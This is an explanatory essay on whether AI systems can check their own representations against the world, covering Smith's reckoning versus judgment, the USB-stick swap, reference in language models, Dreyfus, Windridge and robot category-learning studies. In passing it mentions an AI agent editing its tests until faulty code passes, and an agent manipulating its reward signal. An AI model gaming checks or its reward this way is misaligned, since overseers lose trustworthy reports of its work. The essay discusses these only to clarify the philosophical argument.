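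People easily notice an alternating sequence that the coin learner never detects, because they can try a vast range of patterns and the coin learner can represent only a bias. A file compressor also detects the alternation. People do no better than programs at finding a pattern in the output of a good pseudo-random generator, and if the generator has a slight statistical flaw, a program that runs thousands of tests is far more likely than a person to find it.

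## Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that AI systems reckon but do not judge

Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) thought that people can hold their representations accountable to the things they represent, and that no existing computer can. He called this ability judgment. Computers, in his view, only reckon, which means that they manipulate representations with great skill but people have to check whether the representations fit the world. Smith worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and later taught at Stanford, Indiana, Duke and Toronto. He set out the argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but it began with a programming language he designed for his doctorate.

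### A program that represents its own workings

Smith's dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), was about programs that can represent what they are doing, reason about it and change it. He called this ability reflection and built it into 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp, a programming language that many AI researchers used at the time. A Lisp program normally runs on an interpreter, another program that reads each expression and carries it out. A 3-Lisp program can pause partway through and get from its interpreter the expression being processed, the current values of its variables, and a record of what remains to be done. It can change any of these and then resume. If it was about to divide by zero, for example, it could replace that step with another.

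In *Computational Reflections*, published posthumously by MIT Press in 2026, Smith explains that a reflective system must represent its own abilities to represent and to act, and must be able to act on both. Its description of itself must also be accurate and connected to the running program, so that changing either one changes the other. A diagram of an engine on a garage wall lacks this connection, because redrawing the diagram does not change the engine.

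Describing itself can help a system find faults in its representational scheme. In the 1970s Smith worked with a group at Xerox that was developing KRL, a language for representing knowledge, and he tried to describe KRL's own data structures in KRL. According to the foreword to *Computational Reflections*, the attempt made the designers much more aware of where the language was inconsistent and irregular. They could learn this without looking at anything outside the language, but fixing such faults does not ensure that the language can represent everything in the world, such as the moon.

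Two examples from the book show what a program can miss even with full access to its own workings. Suppose a database uses the label "MSU" for both Michigan State and Montana State. If someone asks whether two students attend the same university, the program compares their labels and may wrongly answer yes. The opposite error can occur when one person has two labels. The philosopher John Haugeland, just after submitting his dissertation at Berkeley, was registered as a student in a course he was teaching. A program that identified students by student number and instructors by personnel number would have treated him as two people, and might have reserved one chair too many.

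A reflective program could replay either calculation and find nothing wrong, because each calculation compared two labels and gave the answer that followed. Smith complains that the standard theory of programming languages would also count these answers as correct, since it treats "MSU" as standing for something in the computer's memory rather than a university. The program can't detect the error because it can examine only the label, and the error lies in the relation between the label and the university.

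Smith traces this difficulty to physics. A machine can respond only to what he calls effective properties, which can make something happen here and now, such as a voltage or the order of some characters. Most properties are not effective. When an astronomer thinks about the Andromeda galaxy, the galaxy acquires the property of being thought about, but no signal of this could reach it for more than two million years. A program's own variables are effective, so it can read them. Whether its records are true usually depends on things it cannot reach, so it has to rely on stand-ins within reach. People have to do this too. Someone walking home who cannot yet see the house relies on memory and landmarks, but if the memory conflicts with where the house is, the memory is wrong.

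Smith therefore thought that self-awareness was the easier problem. At a meeting of philosophers and cognitive scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, someone suggested that the real challenge for AI was to build a self-aware computer. Smith replied that he could trivially build one if someone first told him how to build a system that was aware of a tree. He had already written programs that examined and modified themselves, and was certain they were not conscious of anything.

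Reflection would be more useful for assessing a scheme if programs also represented their assumptions about the world. The university's program assumes that different labels always belong to different people, but ordinarily only the programmers know this. If the program represented this assumption, it could try to check whether it held for a particular course. Smith planned another version of Lisp, designed to cover the relation between its data and things outside the computer. He never completed it, and in his last book he argues that computer science needs a new theory of that relation.

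### Registration

In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith turned to the things that representations are about. According to the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), he asked what must be true of a system for it to register an object as an object. Registration is Smith's word for finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. Early AI researchers gave their programs a list of objects to reason about. Smith thought that they had skipped the hard part, because dividing the world into objects is something intelligence has to achieve.

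Smith's example is a group of islands. Suppose a surveyor is counting the islands in a bay. Counting only land with trees on it might give nine, and counting every rock that stays dry at high tide might give sixty. At low tide, some of those sixty join up and other rocks appear. The number depends on how much detail the surveyor counts. Smith thought this difficulty came from the richness of the world, and he disliked the description philosophers would usually give, that the word "island" is vague. The seabed has a definite shape, with far more detail than any count of islands can record.

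Even though nobody can say how many islands there really are, a scheme for counting them can suit one purpose and fail another. A ferry company may need to know only about the nine islands with trees, but a sailor who relied on the company's list could hit a rock.

Smith thought that neural networks register the world better than symbolic programs do. A symbolic program starts with something like the list of islands. A network starts with something more like depth measurements from all over the bay, which in a photograph would be the brightness of every pixel. Training then finds weak correlations among huge numbers of these measurements, so a slight rise in the seabed can affect the network's output even if nobody would call it an island. Keer (2022) argues in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* that the success of networks at recognising and generating images suggests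 they capture some of the real detail that a list of islands leaves out.

The extra detail should help a system revise its scheme. A program that has kept the depths can later work out where a deep-keeled boat could pass, but one that has stored only "nine islands" cannot. The coin learner had the same problem because it stored only its totals of heads and tails.

In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Smith nevertheless classed both neural networks and symbolic AI as reckoning systems, which he defined as "not themselves capable of holding the content of their representations to account". A chart may show every depth in a bay and still be out of date, and adding more depths will not make it current. According to Philosophy Now's review of his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith thinks the barrier to genuine intelligence is how algorithms engage with the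 world, not a shortage of computing power.

Smith defined judgment, by contrast, as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He also wanted the word to cover wisdom, prudence and even virtue, which go well beyond assessing a scheme. He described judgment as the standard human thinking should aspire to, so he did not assume that people always meet it.

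### The USB stick

Smith's best-known example of what computers lack is about copying a file:

1. A user puts a USB stick into a computer and clicks a button to copy a file to it.
2. Just before the computer starts copying, a trickster pulls out the stick and puts in another.
3. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.
4. At that moment, there need be no physical difference for the computer to detect between the trickster's stick and the original.
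5. The computer therefore cannot distinguish the particular stick that the user meant from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

The trick could fool a person too, but Smith's complaint is that the computer cannot understand the two situations as different. A person who learned about the swap would realise that the file had gone to the wrong stick. The computer still carried out its instruction correctly, because the file went to the stick in the drive.

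Smith used the example against researchers who thought that AI mainly needed closer contact with its surroundings. The computer is already in direct electrical contact with a stick, but it cannot determine from that contact which stick the user meant. Smith held that representation exists to keep track of things beyond such contact. Keer connects this with Smith's earlier idea that representation happens in the "middle distance", where a system is neither rigidly attached to a thing nor completely cut off from it.

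Ordinary computers can do better than the example suggests. Many USB sticks report a serial number, and formatting a stick usually writes an identifier on it. Some companies use software that checks serial numbers and blocks any stick they have not approved. Smith could reply that this software only swaps one description for another, "the stick with this serial number", and that a trickster could copy the serial number too. But people also recognise a stick by descriptions, such as a scratch on its case or where they left it.

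The remaining difference is that a person understands that a stick could fit every description they have and still be the wrong one. A program can represent this possibility if it keeps separate records for the stick the user supplied and the stick now in the drive, and leaves open whether they are the same. It could then express the mistake that Smith's computer could not.

### What Smith thought judgment requires

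The general argument can be put in five premises:

1. To judge whether a representation is right, a system must take the object as an object, meaning something that exists apart from the system's representation of it.
2. It must be able to tell appearance from reality, or how it represents the object from how the object is.
3. When the two conflict, it must defer to the world and give up the representation.
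4. It must care about the difference.
5. No existing approach to AI supplies these abilities, and Smith saw none on the horizon that would.

Smith concludes that AI systems reckon but do not judge. He adds that a system cannot take an object as an object until it takes itself to be a knower. Judgment therefore requires reflection, but the system must represent itself as something that can be wrong about the world, not just read its own variables.

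In his 1985 paper *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith argued that people and computers face the same limits because both must act on partial models. The paper's conditions for learning from the results of an action do not rule out machines. In 2019 Smith still thought that the world exceeds anyone's representation of it, but he had come to think that people can respond to this in a way that existing machines cannot. The two views are compatible because one agent may attend to the world itself while another, with an equally incomplete model, attends only to the model.

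The later argument does not depend on people having a view from outside every scheme, so the fact that nobody has one does not refute it. Smith also did not claim that only human beings could judge. He expected people to live one day with "synthetic intelligent creatures of our own (and ultimately their) design".

The premise about caring depends on whether a system needs to have something at stake, but the others can be tested without settling that. For example, when a pedestrian walks behind a van, a driving system can keep a record of them, predict where they will come out, and match the record to the person who appears. The system treats the pedestrian as still existing when none of its sensors can detect them, which seems to be at least part of taking an object as an object. Smith could say that the record is about the pedestrian only for the engineers, but then he has to say what the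 system would have to do differently. If his answer is that the pedestrian must matter to it, the first premise depends on the fourth.

Programs can also distinguish appearance from reality in a limited way. A navigation program may treat each satellite reading as the car's true position plus some error, so if one reading puts the car in the middle of a lake, the program discounts it. But the program represents both the reading and the true position as coordinates, so it can detect that a coordinate is wrong but not that the driver also needs to know whether a bridge is closed. To detect that its representational scheme is inadequate, a system needs to distinguish everything it can express from how things are. A language model can easily write "my categories may be wrong here", but this helps only if the model then checks them.

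Smith illustrates deference with a program meant to list prime numbers that prints 38. The characters 3 and 8 alone do not reveal the mistake, because in base eleven they stand for forty-one, which is prime. The output is wrong because the programmer was using base ten, and thirty-eight is not prime. Deference also has a direction. If a program adds three and five and gets seven, the programmer has to change the program, since nobody can change the sum.

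Training a neural network has a similar direction, because it adjusts the network when a prediction differs from the data. But this is deference to the data, which may be wrong. If someone has labelled photographs of ketches as yawls, training will correct the network towards the wrong word. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes it when it fails is deferring to something firmer, since the failure does not depend on anyone's label. Yet the agent could instead edit its tests until the faulty program passed, which would remove the conflict without fixing the program. The same system can therefore defer on one occasion and not on another.

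Deferring to the world also cannot mean abandoning a theory whenever an observation conflicts with it. Astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Smith's third premise gives a system the right aim, but it does not help the system tell whether an observation, a claim or the whole scheme is at fault.

Keer has a related complaint about the whole book, which is that she cannot tell when Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and when he is leaving space for a future theory. This is a fair criticism, because Smith does not show an engineer how to build a system that takes objects as objects. A standard can still be useful before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. Long before people understood how eyes work, they could recognise good eyesight and test it by asking someone to read a distant sign. Smith, however, offers few tests of judgment,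 and the USB stick is the nearest he comes to one.

This makes his claim about existing approaches to AI hard to check. Mitchell says the claim remains true today because chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake, a reason that again concerns caring. Smith's own reason was that nobody in AI had begun to work out how to construct judgment. But nobody worked out how to construct it in people either, since Smith says humans came to relate to the world as they do through evolution, society and culture. Training can also produce abilities that a network's developers did not design, so the developers not knowing how to build judgment is weak evidence that a trained system lacks it.

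Smith's last book leaves more room for machines than his 2019 book did. In it, he suggests that the weights of a trained network could represent relations to things out of reach, as very complex patterns. He thinks the hard question is what keeps those representations correct. His versions of Lisp provide an answer for arithmetic. When the interpreter turns (+ 2 3) into 5, it only follows rules for handling expressions, but the rules guarantee that the result stands for the same number as the original expression. A mechanical process can therefore preserve a relation to something it cannot touch. No such rule can guarantee that a record about a person or a USB stick stays correct, because the person may move or someone may swap the stick. A system that keeps such records has to keep checking them.

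### Whether language models refer to things

Smith held that reckoning systems do not understand what their representations are about. He remarks that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein would probably have been appalled by AI systems that model a word's meaning by its associations with other words, because when bricklayers talk they use bricks and trowels as well as the words for them. The computer scientist Terry Winograd, who led the work on KRL with Daniel Bobrow, takes a similar view. In an endorsement on the book's Penguin Random House page, he writes that generative AI produces "coherent hallucinations from tokens". Several philosophers, however, have argued that language models' words do refer to things, or even that the models think.

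The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the history of a language model's words may be enough for them to refer. Many people who use the name "Peano" know little about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that what they do believe may be false, since they credit him with axioms that Richard Dedekind discovered first. They still refer to Peano because they learned the name from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. If ants happened to leave tracks in the shape of his name, the tracks would not refer to anyone, because they have no such history. A language model, by contrast, learns the name from text written by people in the chain.

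If they are right, a language model's words can be about things before any reader interprets them. But this kind of reference requires very little of the speaker. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, though he could refer to both. A speaker in that position could not find out by looking at trees whether "elm" was a useful category. A language model might refer to a USB stick without being able to tell whether it had the right one.

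In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) require more than a chain of speakers. On the theories they draw on, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and some process selected it for doing so. Similarly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Developers often train language models further by having people compare answers and reinforcing the preferred ones. If people prefer true answers, this training can select internal states because they track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on text alone may do the same in limited domains, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation.

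This comes closer to what Smith wanted, because a state with such a function can fail at it, whatever an observer thinks. Smith said that there must be right and wrong for a system and that the difference must matter to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a way to meet the first demand, but their account depends on what the training rewards. If people prefer confident answers whether or not they are true, training will select states that help the model sound confident.

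Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what language models do. ChatGPT answers questions, and answering a question normally involves knowing something, which involves believing it. They conclude from such connections that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions and understand what they say. They reject arguments that start from a list of things models lack, replying in each case that models have the missing thing or that a thinker can do without it. Smith makes this kind of argument, and Cappelen and Dever could fairly ask whether a person who failed one of his conditions would stop being a thinker.

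Their conclusion could be true without refuting Smith, because someone can have beliefs but poor judgment. Ordinary good behaviour is also weak evidence of judgment, since Smith's computer copies the file to the right stick whenever no trickster interferes. To find out whether a system can tell an object from its own description of that object, someone has to observe the system when the description doesn't match the object.

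### An agent with files, logs and cameras

An AI agent of 2026 may be able to run commands, read files and interpret images from a camera. Suppose Maria plugs in a USB stick and asks such an agent to copy the payroll file to it, and a trickster then swaps the stick for another. The agent can read the new stick's serial number and contents. It can also check the computer's log, which may show that one device disconnected at 9:02 and another connected four seconds later. If there is a camera above the desk, its images may show a stranger's hand at that moment. From this evidence the agent can infer that the stick in the drive is probably not Maria's, and ask her before copying anything.

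An agent that did this would pass Smith's test as he stated it, because it would have the resources to treat the two situations as different. It would distinguish "Maria's stick" from "the stick in the drive" and act on what Maria meant. Even if the trickster had copied the serial number and all the files, the agent could still detect the swap from the log and the camera. If the trickster had also wiped the log and covered the camera, Maria might not be able to tell either. Smith could still object that nothing matters to the agent, but that is a different objection from saying it can't tell the sticks apart.

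An agent may have these resources and not use them. If it copied the file at once, it would make the same mistake as Smith's computer, even if it could have explained the difference when asked. Its developers could make it check the serial number every time, but this would protect it against only one trick. Someone might instead leave the stick alone and replace the payroll file. A better test would use many kinds of swap that the agent's instructions do not mention, to find out whether it looks for signs of trouble without being told to.

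Even an agent that passed that test might not be able to assess its representational scheme. The categories "stick", "drive" and "Maria" are adequate throughout Smith's example, and the agent only has to correct a false claim about which stick is in the drive. A harder case would be a device, of a kind attackers have built, that looks like a USB stick but identifies itself to the computer as a keyboard and types commands. An agent that asked only which storage stick was in the drive would be asking the wrong question, because the device is not acting as a storage stick. Today's agents may recognise the trick because people have written about it. If nobody had described that kind of device, an agent would have to notice commands that nobody had typed and suspect that its list of device types was incomplete.

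## Whether checking a scheme requires a body

Two very different arguments link the ability to assess a representational scheme to having a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that people recognise what is relevant through bodily skill, which no store of facts can replace. The AI researcher David Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, argues that a learner can test new categories only by acting and perceiving the results. Dreyfus came to think that a machine would need a body very much like ours, while Windridge counts even a program that crawls the web as embodied.

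### Relevance as a bodily skill

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replies that the hard part is selecting the facts that matter at a given moment, not storing them. Minsky proposed frames, each of which lists the facts normally relevant in a typical situation, such as a birthday party. But to choose the right frame, a program must first identify the situation as a birthday party. It would need another frame for that, and so on without end. Jaeger's regress about relevance has the same form.

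Dreyfus gives the example of betting on a horse race. Bettors usually consider the horse's age, its jockey, its past performance and the competition. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program limited to those four variables could not represent either fact, but an experienced bettor who heard about the allergy would see at once that it mattered.

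Dreyfus drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain this ability. Learner drivers follow rules slowly and consciously until the skill passes to the body and becomes flexible. Perception is also a skill. To feel that a cloth is silk, you have to move your hand in a certain way and expect certain sensations. Dreyfus thought that a machine could at best test a list of hypotheses, whereas a person can sense through their body whether they are coping with a thing, without checking it against a list of traits.

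If he is right, bodily skill can reveal a scheme's failure without using the scheme's own terms. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and drinks milk by mistake is disoriented at first, and tastes neither water nor milk. They notice that something does not fit before they have a category for it. They then recognize it as milk rather than petrol because they are at a meal.

Some AI researchers took this criticism seriously. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but objected that, like ants, the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block comes close, a rule makes the player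 kick it. The programmers had decided beforehand what could be relevant, so Dreyfus concluded that Pengi, like Brooks's robots, avoided the problem of relevance instead of solving it.

An agent's surroundings can also reduce how much it needs to know. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, point out that shoppers don't need to remember where each shop keeps its butter, because every shop has a dairy section that they can see from a distance. Hospital staff cannot see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, so they treat the ones in paper wrappers as clean and the ones in the bin as dirty. Such arrangements let an agent manage with few categories, but they can also hide the scheme's failures. For example, staff would treat a used tongue depressor as clean if someone had rewrapped it.

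In 2007 Dreyfus saw promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain recognises smells. But he thought a machine based on it would need a detailed model of a human body, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, for things to be significant to it in the way they are to us. He saw no chance of anyone building this.

Dreyfus's argument works best against programs that rely on handwritten facts and rules. Training lets a neural network escape both the regress of frames and Jaeger's regress. A language model can explain why an allergy to goldenrod matters to a bet on a horse race, although it has no direct experience of horses. Dreyfus could reply that the model learned what is relevant from writers who had bodies. That is probably true, and it is a reason to expect gaps where nobody has written anything. But people who bet on horses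 also learn much of what they know from talk. His conclusion also concerns machines that must share our judgments of what is significant. A robot that inspects the inside of pipes needs categories that suit pipes, and a human body would not help it check whether they do.

### Keeping track of things when the scheme changes

Windridge notes that most learners that receive data over time keep the same categories and change only their beliefs. He writes R[W] for a world model W expressed in a representational framework R. A fully autonomous learner would have to be able to change both, moving from R[W] to R′[W′]. It would also need some assurance that both descriptions refer to the same things, which he writes as Equiv(R[W], R′[W′]).

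A robot that changes its representational scheme may be unable to use its earlier experience to judge whether the new scheme is better. Suppose a robot describes things by colour and shape, and has learned that the red ball is heavy and the blue ball is light. It then adopts a scheme that merges colour and shape into one property and allows only one colour for each shape, a change Windridge himself imagines. The two balls now look the same to it. The robot cannot tell which of its old records applies to the ball in front of it, or even how many balls it used to recognise. It would have to start learning again after every such change.

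His solution can be put as an argument in five steps:

1. To test a new scheme, a learner must be able to tell that it describes the same things as the old one.
2. The learner cannot find this out by looking at the world without any scheme, so something in the learner has to stay the same through the change.
3. Its perceptual categories cannot play this part, because they are what is changing.
4. Its actions can, because a learner can doubt its position and its picture of the world but not that it has just issued a particular command.
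5. The learner should therefore keep a fixed bottom layer that links commands to sensations, and build new categories in layers above it, each with an action that could show the category to be mistaken.

The fourth step comes from robots that map buildings. Such a robot uses its map to estimate its position and those estimates to draw its map, so it is uncertain about both. It can still make progress because it knows when it has told its wheels to turn left. If someone rewired the wheels at random before every move, the robot could never settle on a map. Windridge compares a successful robot to a person who measures a place by pacing it out.

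He illustrates the layers with driving. At one level, drivers keep track of their distance from the kerb and from other cars. At a higher level, they think about which roads connect. A learner can work out the road network from the detailed description, but not the reverse. A learner that adds the network keeps the detailed layer underneath, so it does not lose track of individual things.

### The container test

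Windridge's main example is a robot that discovers containers. At the bottom layer, the robot represents small volumes of space and can tell when it touches something. It has the category "object" and assumes that two objects cannot be in the same place. While moving at random, much as babies do, it drops a block onto a bucket and finds that the block is inside the space the bucket occupies. It then divides objects into containers and other things, and adds the action "put into".

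The robot can now be wrong in two ways, and it can detect both. It may mistake a particular object for a container, which it can discover by trying to put a block inside. The category itself may also be a bad one, which the robot tests by checking whether the category gives it a shorter description of everything it can do.

As an invented example, suppose the robot has 10 blocks and 40 larger objects, so it can try 400 combinations, and every block fits into every container. If half of the larger objects are containers, recording each result separately takes 400 bits. With the new category, the robot needs one bit for each larger object and perhaps 100 bits to define "container" and state the rule, for a total of 140 bits, so the category is worth having. If only one of the larger objects is a container, the robot can keep its old rule and list ten exceptions at 9 bits each, which takes 90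 bits. The new category would take 106 bits, 100 for the definition and rule and 6 to identify the one container, so the robot should do without it. Windridge adds that the category is of little use if the robot cannot learn to recognise containers.

A short description is not enough, because the shortest one would put everything into a single category. Windridge therefore also requires the agent to still be able to perceive whether each action has succeeded. For example, a robot that called everything a "thing" could not tell a block in the bucket from a block beside it.

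The same test can favour describing a picture by objects instead of pixels. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels takes 100 bits. If it always shows the same two small shapes, each in one of 100 positions, there are only 10,000 possible pictures, and fewer than 14 bits are enough. Windridge's compression test does not support his claim that a brain connected from birth only to a video camera would never divide the world into objects. Ordinary video compression saves space by recording that a patch of pixels has moved, and it does this without acting on the scene. The advantage of action is that the learner can choose its own tests. The robot can drop a block onto an unfamiliar bowl, while a passive observer has to wait for someone else to do it.

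A category can pass this test and still leave out a great deal, because the result depends on which actions the agent tries. A robot that only moves blocks will count a sieve as a container, because a sieve does hold blocks. It would discover the problem only if it started carrying water. Windridge accepts that the best representation depends on its purpose. But if every scheme is to stay open to correction by the world, the agent has to keep trying new kinds of action, including some that its current goals do not require.

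He also writes that such a learner comes to perceive only what it thinks it can change. This seems to rule out astronomy, since nobody can move the moon. He could answer that pointing a telescope is an action that changes what the astronomer sees.

### Translating goals into a new scheme

An agent that judges a new scheme by its usefulness needs goals, and it may have stated those goals in the old scheme. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent could avoid it by pursuing a sensation instead, such as a reward signal, because its possible sensations stay the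 same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

He proposes a translation instead. For each state in the new model, a function φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The agent then values a new state at

value of new state = sum over old states of (probability of correspondence × old value)

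In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns the corridor has five places.

To find φ, a computer program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, and adjusts the two until the models agree as closely as possible. It translates a new state into the old model, works out what moving left would do there, and translates the answer back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The program does the same for moving right and for what the agent would see. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

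| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems sensible. If it had originally wanted to stand at the third of the four places, it would now value the fourth place at 1 and the middle one at about a half.

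The translation preserves a place's role in the model, but not necessarily the designers' reason for choosing it. If they picked the right-hand end because it was three steps from the left-hand end, the agent should now stop at the fourth place, but the method sends it to the fifth. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

The agent's actions again link the two schemes. Even if both ends of the corridor looked the same, the commands "left" and "right" would stop the program from matching the corridor with its mirror image. De Blanc assumes that the lists of commands and sensations never change, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors.

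### Whether the bottom layer must stay fixed

If the bottom layer never changes, the learner can never correct it. Windridge concedes part of this when he says that an agent could not distinguish a rearrangement of its commands from a matching rearrangement of space. A robot whose left and right had been swapped from the start might build a mirror-image map and still navigate well. That would be as harmless as the shifted meanings in Putnam's argument. A missing sense is more serious. The robot's bottom layer could always represent a container, which is an arrangement of volumes, but adding layers above touch and volume will never give the robot a category for hot things.

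People can revise even the link between action and perception. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, people looked at their hands through a prism that shifted everything sideways, and later marked where the corners of a square appeared to be. People who moved their own hands while looking through the prism learned to correct for the shift, but those whose hands stayed still or were moved by an experimenter did not.

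Windridge's argument is consistent with this result, because people wearing prisms still know which movement they meant to make. But the argument shows only that something must stay fixed during each change of scheme, not that the same thing must stay fixed during all of them. Neurath's sailors can later replace the planks they are standing on now. Similarly, a robot could recalibrate its camera by touch, and later recalibrate its sense of touch with the camera.

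### The kitten experiment

In 1963 Held and Hein tested whether animals must move themselves to learn to see. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair could walk around, and its movements pulled the other along in a small carrier, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put each kitten on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often.

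Hein and colleagues later tested whether the passive kittens were simply afraid to move. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens then succeeded on the visual cliff with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, a difference that general fearfulness could not explain.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. In their study, some kittens could not walk around but had toy racing cars to watch, while others could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one. This suggests that walking is unnecessary if something else holds the animal's attention. The study does not show that a completely passive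 animal could learn to see, because these kittens could still move their heads.

The kitten experiments are also weak evidence about AI because every kitten had a body, and the researchers were testing depth perception, not whether an animal can discover that its categories are inadequate. The results support Windridge's view that action helps a learner connect what it does with what it sees, but they do not show that a learner without a body could never make that connection.

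### Robots that form their own categories

Robots allow a more direct test, because their designers know which categories the robots started with. In *Autonomous Development of a Grounded Object Ontology by a Learning Robot*, Modayil and Kuipers (2007) began with a wheeled robot that mapped rooms with a laser on the assumption that nothing moves. When the laser detected something where the map showed clear space, the reading did not fit the map. The robot grouped such readings together, followed each group over time and treated it as an object. It built up the shapes of ten objects this way, including a recycling bin.

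By moving at random, the robot also learned to turn to face an object, drive up to it and push it. It succeeded in all ten attempts to push an object to a spot two metres away, finishing on average 9 centimetres from the target after a little over four minutes.

This robot switched from a scheme of fixed obstacles to one that included movable things because some readings did not fit the first. But its designers had already diagnosed the problem and written the procedure that turned unexplained readings into objects. The robot could not respond to other failures in the same way. For example, it treated every object as something it could push, and could not form a category for things too heavy to move.

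*A Behavior–Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories* (Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that learned about containers, four years before Windridge published his example. The two-armed humanoid robot worked with ten objects, such as buckets and baskets, both the right way up and upside down. It dropped a small block over each one, then grasped, moved, shook, flipped and dropped the object while recording sounds and video. It grouped the objects by what happened, without being told which were containers, and its two groups closely matched the ones a person would make. The robot then learned what the members of each group looked like, and correctly classified 29 of 30 new objects by sight.

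The researchers made the category easy to find, since half the objects were containers and the robot's actions were well suited to revealing the difference. They also told the robot which object it was handling in each trial. So the experiment shows that a robot can form the category "container" from the results of its own actions, but it does not address the problem of recognising the same object after a change of scheme.

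The most recent experiment, reported in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (Kilic, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated robot arm to push, lift and put down a ball, a cube and three long blocks 5,000 times at random. A neural network had to predict how each object would move and what forces would act on the arm. The network could pass on only three bits about the object and five about the action, so it had to sort objects into at most eight categories and actions into at most 32. To predict well, it had to group together things that behaved alike.

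The arm then received five new objects, including a torus, shaped like a ring doughnut. From its appearance, the network classed the torus as a ball. But a torus does not roll freely when the arm pushes it, and after three trials the system classed it with the cube. Categories based on behaviour led to more successful stacking than categories based on appearance. With the objects from its training, the system succeeded in 40 to 70 percent of stacking attempts, depending on the object, compared with 17 to 38 percent for a standard method that imitates recorded movements. With the torus the advantage was small, 56 percent against 54.

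Pushing the torus revealed a difference that the picture had not, which shows why action is useful. However, the system could only move the torus from one existing category to another. It picks the category whose predictions are least wrong, even if every category predicts badly, much as a Bayesian learner compares only the hypotheses on its list. The system could be made to look for a new category whenever even the best prediction was poor, but Kilic and colleagues did not include this in their experiment.

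*Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026) describes a simulated learner that is meant to take that step. It starts with three categories (apple, banana and cup) and can add more. In another test, it starts with only shape and size and can begin to use colour, texture, position or weight. In that test, it extends its scheme by choosing from features already available to it.

### Web crawlers and language models

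Windridge thinks his argument also applies to a program that has no physical body, such as a web crawler. The crawler's basic action is to move from one page to another, and its location is always the page it is on. It cannot change this basic ability, but it can build new categories on top of it, such as subjects it discovers in the pages and can use to search them.

By this standard, a language model that uses tools can be embodied too. It may have only a few basic actions, such as running a command or opening a page, and receive the results as input. Suppose it finds that some web addresses show different text on different visits. It might propose a category of pages that depend on who is asking, then test it by opening the same addresses with and without logging in. If the category replaced a long list of odd results with a short rule, it would pass the same test as "container". A language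 model that only answers questions from what it learned in training does none of this.

Most of a language model's categories, however, come from text rather than from its own actions. Windridge wants each layer to develop from the one below, so that the agent can test every category by acting. A model may use the word "container" fluently without connecting it to anything it can do. It can still test the category later if it has a suitable tool, and the category's origin does not determine whether the test is good.

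For finding an inadequate scheme, having a body matters less than whether the agent's actions can have results that its designers did not plan for. In Griffith and colleagues' laboratory, for example, the block sometimes rolled off the table. A simulated arm can encounter only what follows from the simulator's rules, while an agent on the web has no body in the ordinary sense but deals with pages that other people keep changing. Dreyfus would not count a web crawler as embodied in his sense, and Smith would add that causal contact is not enough, as he argued with his example of the USB stick, but neither objection shows that a test has to be physical.

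## Whether checking a scheme requires having something at stake

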